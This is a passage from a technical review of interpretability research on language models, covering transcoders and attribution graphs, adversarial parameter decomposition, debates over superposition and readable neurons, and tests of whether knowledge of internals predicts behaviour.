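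Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. When it replaced all the MLPs at once, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The researchers excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on all text would probably be higher. But they kept the original model's attention layers, which made the test easier.

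### Attribution graphs

A replacement that disagrees with the model this often can't explain individual outputs, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model and record its attention patterns and normalisation factors, then hold these fixed in the replacement. They also add an error term at each layer and position, equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's output. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

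With these values fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

effect = strength of the source feature × weight from source to target

An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows from the words of the prompt, through the features, to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the graph's nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%.

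In one example, the model has to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contains a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for saying that word's first letter in the right place. These features then strengthen another feature for saying "DAG".

The error terms are a gap in this account, because the graph shows what they affect but not where they come from. When Ameisen and colleagues analysed a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

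Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves a second gap in the graph's explanation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" occurred earlier but omits the interesting part of the computation, which is that the model attended to that name because it followed "Aunt". Older work on induction heads had already explained this step. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

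Even where the graph is complete, the replacement model may compute the right output differently from the original model. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained on single layers showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into features in layer 1. The collapsed version is easier to read, but it would hide a real chain if the original model has one.

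Ameisen and colleagues tested for such differences by making the same change in the replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, so the replacement was much worse at predicting effects many layers later.

Interpreting the features is difficult too. The researchers first thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it detected additions of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. They found the mistake by testing every pair of numbers up to 99, but most concepts can't be tested exhaustively. Features can also be too narrow. On twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", no single feature was active every time. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it tends to get worse as the transcoder gets larger.

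### Splitting the weights

Activations are the results of a computation, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that reading them does not immediately explain how the model produced them. Parameter decomposition therefore divides the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix W into a sum of simple pieces:

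W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece is a rank-one matrix. Given an input vector *x*, it computes the number V·x and outputs the vector U multiplied by that number. There can be more pieces than the original matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small.

Any matrix has infinitely many such splits. The method looks for one in which only a few pieces affect the output for each token.

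An earlier version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, gave every component its own full set of weights, so each one took as much memory as the whole model. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, introduced the rank-one pieces and tested them by removing random combinations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted that method to transformers and applied it to part of GPT-2 small. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds an adversary, an optimisation procedure that searches for the most damaging combination to remove.

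### Letting an adversary choose what to remove

A second neural network estimates a causal importance *g*, between 0 and 1, for every piece at every token. A value of 1 means the piece is necessary there, and 0 means removing it should make no difference. This network takes as input the model's activations from all layers and the whole text, including tokens after the one being scored. Based on the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list, it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it examines.

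The test then multiplies each piece by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where *r* can be any number from 0 to 1. If *g* is 1, the mask is 1 and the piece stays. If *g* is 0, the mask equals *r*, so the test can remove the piece, keep it or weaken it. The output should stay the same for every choice of *r*.

This rule is much stricter than removing all the unimportant pieces at once, because it exposes effects that cancel out. If one piece raises a token's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5, so the stricter rule counts both as important.

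The stricter rule also excludes decompositions that are just lookup tables. Such a decomposition could have one piece for each training text, designed to produce the right output on that text and marked as important only there. It would reproduce the model perfectly with all other pieces removed, but would have no connection to how the model works. It fails under the stricter rule because some of the other pieces can stay switched on, and they ruin the output.

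A decomposition that passes also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of pieces explains the model's output on one text and a second set explains its output on another, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. Without this property, thousands of correct explanations for single texts might not explain the model as a whole.

There are too many combinations to test them all. With nearly 10,000 pieces in use and about 200 of them needed at a given token, the number of ways to keep or remove the rest has more than 2,900 digits. Random sampling is likely to miss the combinations that cause the largest errors, so VPD adjusts *r* step by step in whichever direction most increases the error.

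The full training objective is a weighted sum of five terms:

L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_random + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_remainder

In the table, D(r) is the KL divergence between the original model's output and its output with the masks applied. The sums run over all pieces and are averaged over tokens. *n* is the total of gᵖ for one piece over a batch of text.

| Term | In symbols | What it rewards |
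|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | D(r) for the worst r found | The same output under damaging removals |
| Random | D(r) for random r | The same output under typical removals |
| Importance | Σ gᵖ | Few important pieces per token |
| Frequency | Σ gᵖ log₂(1 + n) | Pieces that each do one job |
| Remainder | Average of the squared entries of Δ | Pieces that add up to the original weights |

The exponent *p* falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the importance term closer to a count of the pieces in use.

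The frequency term discourages pieces that combine unrelated jobs. Suppose one piece matters at eight positions in a batch, four for each of two jobs. Splitting it into two pieces leaves the importance total at 8, so the importance term doesn't favour the split. But the frequency total falls from 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25, to 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or about 19. Bushnaq and colleagues found this formula partly by trial and error, and say there may be better ones.

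### How well the pieces reproduce the model

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and was trained on text from the Pile, a large public collection of varied writing. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices, which contain 28 million weights. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, but the decomposition used only 9,972. On average, the model needed 205 of these, or 2.1%, to process a token.

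They then compared the model's loss on new text when different pieces were switched on. The last column gives the share of its total training computation that the original model had used when it had the same loss.

| What runs | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important pieces, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
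| Important pieces only | 2.94 | 11.8% |

With only the important pieces, the model performs about as well as it did after an eighth of its training. The same result would score 97% on a loss-recovered scale where uniform guessing scores 0%. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite a 16-million-feature autoencoder that replaced the activity of a single layer of GPT-4 and left the model performing about as well as one trained with 10% of the computation. They caution that such comparisons assume both models used their training computation about equally well.

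The adversary did much more damage than random removal. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. Giving every token the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so the 160-step search made the output far worse than uniform guessing by altering only pieces that supposedly don't matter.

Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but argue that complete robustness would be too strict a requirement. In a model with superposition, unused circuits each add a little noise, which mostly cancels out. An adversary could prevent this cancellation by removing only the unused circuits that push the output in one direction. To limit this, the evaluation makes the adversary use the same choices on all 128 texts in a batch. The researchers do not know how much robustness is enough for explanations to combine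 reliably.

They also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs, first with one and then with the other. VPD increased the loss less for a given number of active parts, by all three ways of counting them. But they had trained VPD to reproduce the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce the activity of each layer. When they trained both on the same objective, VPD no longer had a clear lead, although its results depended less on the objective than the transcoders' did.

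VPD's pieces were about as easy to interpret as features from ordinary transcoders, but only when the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1, which contribute little to the output. To measure this, they gave a language model five texts and had it pick out the one on which the piece or feature was not active.

VPD did clearly better than transcoders on feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of pieces available to VPD eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. VPD's stable count is some evidence that its pieces reflect structure in the model rather than the researcher's settings.

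### Attention computations spread over several heads

An attention head can do several jobs and can share a job with other heads. VPD can detect this sharing because a piece of a query or key matrix can span all the heads in a layer.

Once the query and key matrices are sums of pieces, the score for how well a query matches a key is also a sum, with one term for each pair of query and key pieces:

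score = Σ (query piece's reading) × (match between the pieces) × (key piece's reading)

How strongly a query piece matches a key piece depends on the head and on the distance between the tokens. In the second of the model's four layers, one query piece and one key piece match strongly at short distances in several of the six heads. Both pieces are important on more than 96% of tokens. When the researchers ablated the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Studying each head separately would have divided this one computation among several heads.

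The same query piece also works with a key piece that responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common words, which lets the heads attend to the most recent boundary in the text. Later layers may use this information to close brackets or continue a list.

A third computation detects phrases such as "it is" and "there seems". One query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and two key pieces respond to "it" and "there". A verb can also attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, which someone who had only the description "detects *it is* and *there is*" would not predict.

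### Circuits with six pieces or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues also built attribution graphs from pieces instead of features. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. They searched for the pieces behind this prediction, first without an adversary and then with one.

The circuit found without the adversary has six pieces. Four carry the information that a princess is female to the next word, and two respond to the verb "lost" and favour a pronoun. These six alone gave "her" a probability of 90%. But when the adversary could choose the strengths of the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.05%, because the six could not counteract the parts of the model that favour other words.

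When the search included the adversary, it kept 150 pieces. The probability of "her" was then 44% under adversarial removal, so even this circuit was incomplete. The researchers traced only its two strongest pathways.

A second example shows how a circuit can give a wrong prediction when the rest of the model is switched off. The model has to close an angle bracket after "u, v", and gives the right symbol a probability of 55%. Removing the attention output pieces of the second layer at the last position reduces this to 1.5%. Bushnaq and colleagues removed the same pieces from their circuit of 158 pieces. With everything outside the circuit switched off, the probability stayed close to 100%, which would suggest that the removed pieces don't matter. When the adversary controlled the pieces outside the circuit instead, the probability fell to 2.1%, close to the full model's 1.5%.

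*linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, a post announcing the work, argues that this casts doubt on most circuits found without an adversary. Drori's pruned circuits are consistent with that concern, since they did the task but misrepresented the full model. But the evidence from VPD covers only a few prompts in one small model, and the test's result depends on how thoroughly the adversary searches.

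### Editing the model by hand

If researchers know what a piece does, they should be able to change it and predict the result. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". Colons have many other uses, so they could not simply change how the model treats every colon. But they found six pieces in one MLP matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon and rarely to anything else.

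They chose one of the six pieces and replaced its output vector U with −αu, where *u* is the direction that raises the score of the token "o" and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is needed because the number this piece computes from its input is negative for emoticons, so the two signs cancel. The edit made "o" more likely after the first character of an emoticon, as intended.

It also had side effects, which the researchers measured as the KL divergence between the edited and original models. One measure covered the 20 tokens on either side of each emoticon, and the other covered all text where the piece should not matter. For comparison, they trained the same matrix with LoRA, a standard method that adds a small learned correction to the weights.

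With 10 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the hand edit near emoticons but more in other text. With 947, it did better on both measures. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose this task because the model had pieces devoted almost entirely to emoticons. The edit shows that a description of one piece can predict the main effect of changing it, but not that the description covers everything the piece does.

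This problem appeared in a later experiment on the same model. *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* describes an attempt to remove the model's ability to predict German by changing the strength of one piece, whose automatic label mentioned only German. Training on four German tokens was enough to find a strength that reduced the model to chance on German with little harm to English, whereas LoRA needed 32 tokens. The edit also left French and Spanish almost untouched, although nothing in the training protected them. But it damaged Italian, which the label gave no reason to expect, and a closer look at the texts on which the piece was active suggested that it was not specific to German.

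### What a whole-model account still lacks

Most of the 9,972 pieces have only an automatic label, and the researchers found several labels that missed part of what a piece does. Some pieces also seem to respond to more than one kind of text. For example, one of the pieces that carry the information about the princess responds to female names and to some scientific text. Even a correct label, like a feature description, rarely specifies how strongly the piece responds. The importance values don't provide this information in an understandable way, because they come from a large network that nobody has interpreted and that needs the model's activations as input.

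Researchers also don't fully understand how the pieces interact. An attribution graph measures how strongly one piece influenced another on a particular prompt, but it does not give the rule that connects them. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute the model's output from the graph alone. Many pieces feed into the same MLP neurons, which respond non-linearly, so one piece's effect can depend on what the others contribute. Early results suggest these interactions are simpler than they could have been, but the researchers do not consider this firm evidence. The method might also be poor at separating several circuits in a layer if the model used all of them on every token.

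The decomposition was also limited in size. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 28 million weights and left out the token table, which contains more than half of their model's parameters. GPT-2 small has about 85 million weights in its attention and MLP matrices, three times as many, and no one has yet published a VPD decomposition of all of them.

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the computation needed by decomposing only what the model uses on chosen inputs and leaving everything else in one large component. They extracted the part of a four-layer model that handles CSS, the language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition had needed. In a twelve-layer model, they removed or changed memorised passages with negligible side effects on other text. The method makes models with as many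 layers as GPT-2 small easier to study, but only by leaving most of the model unexplained.

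## Are the neurons of ordinary models understandable as they stand?

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and parameter decomposition all divide a model into new parts, because most researchers had concluded that its neurons were too hard to understand directly. Several studies challenged that conclusion in late 2026. If they are right, researchers could describe GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons one by one, without training a second network to interpret them.

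### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. They first noticed such neurons in image models. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Language models appeared to have even more polysemantic neurons.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how a network can store features in overlapping form. They trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of feature strengths *x* into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

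x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W compresses the features, Wᵀ expands the result, *b* shifts each recovered value, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored only two features when all five were common, but stored all five when each was rare, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a feature of strength 1 adds a false signal of cos 72°, or about 0.31, to each of its two neighbours. A negative *b* cancels signals this small, and ReLU removes the negative signals that the other two features receive. Mistakes arise mainly when several features occur together, which seldom happens when features are rare.

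If MLPs stored features this way, describing neurons one at a time would be of little use. Scores from 2023 seemed to confirm this. In an OpenAI project, GPT-4 wrote descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, then used them to predict how strongly each neuron would respond to each token. About 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

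A model can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes other ways they can arise. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features with strengths *a* and *b*. If one neuron's activation is (a + b)/√2 and the other's is (a − b)/√2, both neurons respond to both features. But the two features fit into the layer's two dimensions without overlapping, so there is no superposition.

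### The argument that researchers misread the evidence

Both 2023 scores appear in Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, started the OpenAI project and helped find the InceptionV1 examples that persuaded many researchers that superposition occurs. The essay argues that those examples had more ordinary causes.

InceptionV1's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. When Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. This suggests that the original network had a training problem rather than too little capacity. Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. The smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, rather than neurons that combined unrelated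 things as superposition would predict. For example, a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds.

Another famous example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into dog neurons. Researchers had assumed that later layers recovered the car feature from those neurons, but Cammarata now says that nothing does.

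Cammarata thinks the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape found in both, according to the news summary *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Other mixtures come from what the essay calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron begins to detect additional, related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

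The language model in Cammarata's main estimate, Qwen3-32B, has a newer type of neuron than GPT-2. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) explains that each of these gated neurons has three weight vectors, one for a gate, one for a linear input and one for the output. With *g*, *u* and *w* for the three vectors and *x* for the vector the neuron reads, the calculation is

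activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

contribution to the residual stream = activation × w

SiLU keeps large positive values and pushes most negative ones towards zero, so *g* determines whether the neuron is open. But u·x can be negative while the neuron is open, and the neuron then adds a multiple of −w. Cammarata therefore treats the positive and negative sides of each neuron as two poles with separate roles.

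In preliminary audits, about 90% of the poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

The 1.7% and 90% figures can't be compared directly, because they use different criteria and come from very different models. To count towards the 1.7%, a description had to predict activations well, while the 90% comes from judging whether a pole's activity makes sense as one job. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations are included. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Closer examination of small samples gave about 97% when only strong activations were counted.

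A complete description of what a neuron responds to is more useful for prediction than a good reason why those things belong together. Someone who knows only that a neuron detects "iy" would not expect it to respond to "do it yourself", even if the connection looks natural afterwards.

Other researchers were cautious. In the same news summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the computation in the most capable models. That figure can be compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because giving a neuron a sensible label is much easier than explaining how it computes its activation and what the rest of the model does with it.

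### How many neurons does the model need for one token?

In November 2026, Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published more systematic measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model is divided into many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

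Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts for every token and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%, which they call a modest effect. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the same increase would take the loss from 2.71 to 2.79, a level that model had reached somewhere between 27% and 82% of the way through its training computation. The weak activations therefore still contribute, though much less than you would expect from their number.

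The same model can seem to need 8%, 12% or 18% of its neurons, depending on which neurons are counted and how they are ranked. The Goodfire test left each layer's shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026) calculated that the test keeps about 18% of the active neurons once the shared expert is included. If all the active neurons are ranked together, 12% must be kept to stay within the same increase in loss.

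The post also tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each one, it measured how many neurons the model must keep per token to hold the increase in loss to 2.9%. Larger models in the same family needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose steeply. The other families of dense models, which have no experts or router, showed the same pattern:

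| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers cover everything the model does with a token, but a narrow behaviour can need far fewer neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. It also found that circuits made of neurons were as small and as faithful as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, which removes one of the main reasons for preferring the autoencoders. Small circuits for single behaviours do not make the whole output easy to explain, because a page of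 ordinary text involves many such behaviours at once.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. inneratom-ai's post reports that neurons inside experts respond strongly to only a few different tokens, but only when measured on the tokens that the router sends them. inneratom-ai then replaced the router's groups in two mixture-of-experts models with groups from k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the selectivity came from the grouping and not from the neurons themselves. inneratom-ai did not repeat this check on the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

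### Can a description predict when a neuron fires?

To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it and how later neurons use its output. They then grouped the occasions when these circuits were similar and called each group a mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic, but found that even these had few modes that affected the model's output.

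AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each one. A separate language model, the judge, used the descriptions in three tests.

In the detection test, the judge reads a passage and predicts whether the neuron will fire anywhere in it. It was right 95% of the time when distinguishing passages on which the neuron fires from random text. This is the highest of the scores, but random text makes the test fairly easy. A judge told only that a neuron responds to Colorado can reject a recipe or a football report without knowing whether the neuron also responds to Utah.

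The score would also mean less on ordinary text, where most neurons seldom fire strongly. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 1 passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron does so. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would flag 95 of the 100 on which the neuron fires strongly, but it would also flag 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be right. The judge may make fewer false flags than in this example, but 95% accuracy on a selected set of passages does not rule them out.

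The simulation test requires more detail. The judge estimates the neuron's activation at each token, and the researchers compare the effect of using these estimates with the damage from ablating the neuron. The estimates undid 73% of the reversible damage. If ablation raised the loss by 0.010, and at most 0.008 of that could be undone, a score of 73% would mean that the estimates undid about 0.006.

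Measuring the effect on the model's loss is a better test than the correlation used in 2023, because it shows how much a description's errors matter. The research group EleutherAI points out that descriptions that are too broad can still score well on correlation. For example, if a neuron responds to the word "stop" only in certain contexts, a judge who expects it to respond to every "stop" can still get a high correlation.

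The 73% applies only to the damage from ablating one neuron when it is strongly active. It therefore does not show how the descriptions would do on Leo Gao's harder test if estimates replaced thousands of neurons at once.

In the third test, input synthesis, the judge uses the description to write a text that should activate the neuron, rather than predicting the neuron's response to an existing text. These texts made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions therefore generalise beyond the examples that researchers had seen, at least for producing text that activates a neuron. But a description can be good enough for this and still miss other things that activate the neuron.

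In all of this work, the strongest activations were the most important to the model and the easiest to describe. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above the 97th percentile or, on the negative side, below the 3rd. Tigges and colleagues conclude that a short description can cover a neuron's important activity even if it fails for weak activations.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a LessWrong critique, raises a different problem, the choice of text. It compares the Goodfire results with the original aim of mechanistic interpretability, which was to anticipate harmful behaviour in untested situations. A description that works well on ordinary text may miss what the neuron does on the unusual prompts where that behaviour appears. For example, if a sample contained no tornadoes, the neuron with the rare tornado mode would seem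 to respond only to Colorado.

### What each neuron adds to the output

A neuron may respond to many different inputs, but it has only one output vector, which it multiplies by its activation. Its effect on the output might therefore be easier to understand than what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explored this idea in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme.

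One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel writer is John, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automatic description of the texts that activate the neuron did not mention "John".

Shone and Dunlap used outputs to re-examine three objections to studying neurons:

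- **Neurons fire on unrelated inputs.** In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the stream at once.
- **Representations change between layers.** When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.
- **Facts are spread over many neurons.** They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. But most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to that fact.

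The first result covers only what a neuron does when it fires, so it doesn't show that each neuron has a single function. The "John" neuron counts as clean by this measure because it adds a single concept, but predicting when it will fire still requires knowing about both the password program and the Gospel.

The third result helps more with interpreting a model than with predicting its behaviour. Several related neurons can push the model towards the same answer, so no single neuron determines whether it gets a fact right. To predict the answer, a researcher would have to add up the neurons' contributions, including those that favour a wrong answer, which would require fairly accurate activations.

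Neurons are already useful for some practical tasks, even without a complete description of what they do. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training a classifier. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

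### Where does the overlap occur?

Even if neurons are mostly free of superposition, it could still exist elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that features probably overlap in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The argument concerns well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since a model with spare capacity can represent its features without overlap.

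Part of the reasoning is that compression is more necessary in the residual stream than in the MLPs. In GPT-2 small, all 36,864 neurons and 144 attention heads communicate through the stream's 768 dimensions, while each MLP has 3,072 neurons for a single layer's work. The other part is that overlapping features interfere with one another, and Linsefors argues that overlap throughout the model would cause too much interference. A model could use some of its neurons to correct the errors, but that would probably take more neurons than the overlap saved. Linsefors also notes that adversarial parameter decomposition found fewer active MLP pieces than there are MLP neurons, whereas we would expect more if the neurons held features in superposition.

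That last piece of evidence comes from one small model and one method, so it is not conclusive. But the distinction explains how Elhage and colleagues could be right about their tiny networks while Cammarata is right about neurons. The tiny networks had to store features in too few dimensions and recover them later, which is more like what the residual stream does than what an MLP does.

Prediction would still be difficult if the overlap moved to the residual stream, because neurons read from it. A neuron with a single clear job would still pick up some interference from unrelated features, so a correct description of the neuron could still predict slightly wrong activations. These small errors would matter most for weak activations, which the Goodfire descriptions predict least well.

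### What this means for a model of GPT-2's size

Most of the evidence for readable neurons comes from models far larger than GPT-2 small. The closest comparison is the smallest Gemma 3 model, which needs about 14,000 neurons for each token. That is 37.9% of its neurons, which implies a total of about 37,000, almost exactly as many as GPT-2 small has. If GPT-2 small needs a similar share, a description of how it processes one token would have to include about 14,000 neurons.

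Many of those neurons would be only moderately active. Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which make up only about 6% of its activations. With the same cut-offs, at least five-sixths of the activations needed in a model like the smallest Gemma would fall outside those ranges. A method that describes only strong activations well would therefore leave out much more of a small model than of a large one.

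Neurons in small dense models may also be harder to describe. Korznikov and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons in their dense story model, and these did only somewhat better than guessing. The Goodfire score of 95% came from a different test and from agents that could run experiments, so better descriptions may explain part of the gap between the two results.

GPT-2's neurons also differ in design, because they have no gate. Each one computes a single weighted sum of its inputs and applies a function called GELU, whose output never falls below about −0.17. Only its positive pole can therefore be strongly active, which should make it simpler to describe. But it can't require two conditions at once by multiplying two sums, as a gated neuron can. Cammarata credits architectural improvements for much of the gain in InceptionV1, so the results for newer language models may not carry over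 to a design from 2019. The 1.7% score came from a GPT-2 model, but that score alone doesn't show how much better today's tools would do on the same neurons.

One study did find readable neurons in GPT-2 small itself, and did so mostly from the weights. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) starts with heads in the first layer that spread their attention widely over the text. It approximates the normalisation step so that a head's match with an earlier token splits into a part *p* for the token's position and a part *c* for its content. The attention weight of token *j* is then roughly

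weight = exp(pⱼ + cⱼ) / Z

Z is the sum that the attention weights are divided by so that they add up to 1. It normally depends on the whole text, but for these heads it is stable enough to estimate once, from a single calibration text. With Z fixed, each earlier token contributes separately, and the heads' combined output is approximately the sum of these contributions. Researchers can then calculate from the model's weights how each token would push a neuron in the first MLP up or down.

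This uncovered hundreds of neurons that respond to the general character of the surrounding text, including some that had not been active on the calibration text. One neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. A word such as "colour" would push it one way and "color" the other, and the total would indicate which kind of English the writer uses. The calculation gives each word's contribution, so it comes closer to predicting activations than a label such as "detects British spelling" does.

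Like the attempt to describe layer 0 by hand, this method depends on the first layer's input being simple. To predict GPT-2 small's next token, researchers would need activations for thousands of neurons across all twelve layers. They would also need to know where the 144 attention heads attend, which descriptions of individual neurons don't provide.

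## Has knowledge of the internals predicted behaviour on untested inputs?

Someone who understands a model's internals too poorly to predict its next token on ordinary text might still predict something narrower, such as whether the model will get a task right when the wording changes. Researchers have tested this several times since 2023, mostly on models other than GPT-2 small.

### What a fair test requires

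A fair test of prediction meets three conditions:

- **The researchers fix the prediction before anyone runs the model on the input.** Otherwise they can adjust the explanation until it fits the result.
- **The inputs differ from those that led to the explanation.** *Position* (2026), a paper on studying how models change during training, recommends changes that leave the supposed mechanism intact but break competing shortcuts. Drori's sentences about two people of the same gender worked this way.
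- **The prediction competes with one from a forecaster who sees only the model's past outputs.** Looking inside has to improve on that forecast, just as it had to improve on the English speaker's guess of "Mary".

Few studies meet all three. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting where a model will fail to generalise as a significant challenge for interpretability.

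### Simplified models that match only on familiar inputs

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) gave an early warning about the common practice of simplifying a model's activations and then interpreting the simpler version. The test models were two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer, trained on strings of brackets. The brackets came in 20 types and were nested up to ten deep, and the model had to close the most recent open bracket with the right type.

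The researchers simplified the queries and keys of the second layer's head either by keeping only the few directions along which these vectors varied most, or by replacing each vector with the nearest of a small set of typical ones. In a third version, they left the vectors unchanged but made the head attend only to its best match.

On bracket patterns from the training data, a simplified version of the model that used only four directions reproduced nearly all of the original's predictions. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often disagreed with it, so someone relying on that version would have predicted failures that did not happen. The single-match version agreed with the original on new patterns. When brackets were nested more deeply than in training, the original was right about 75% of the time and the single-match version did slightly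 better, so someone relying on it would have missed some of the original's failures.

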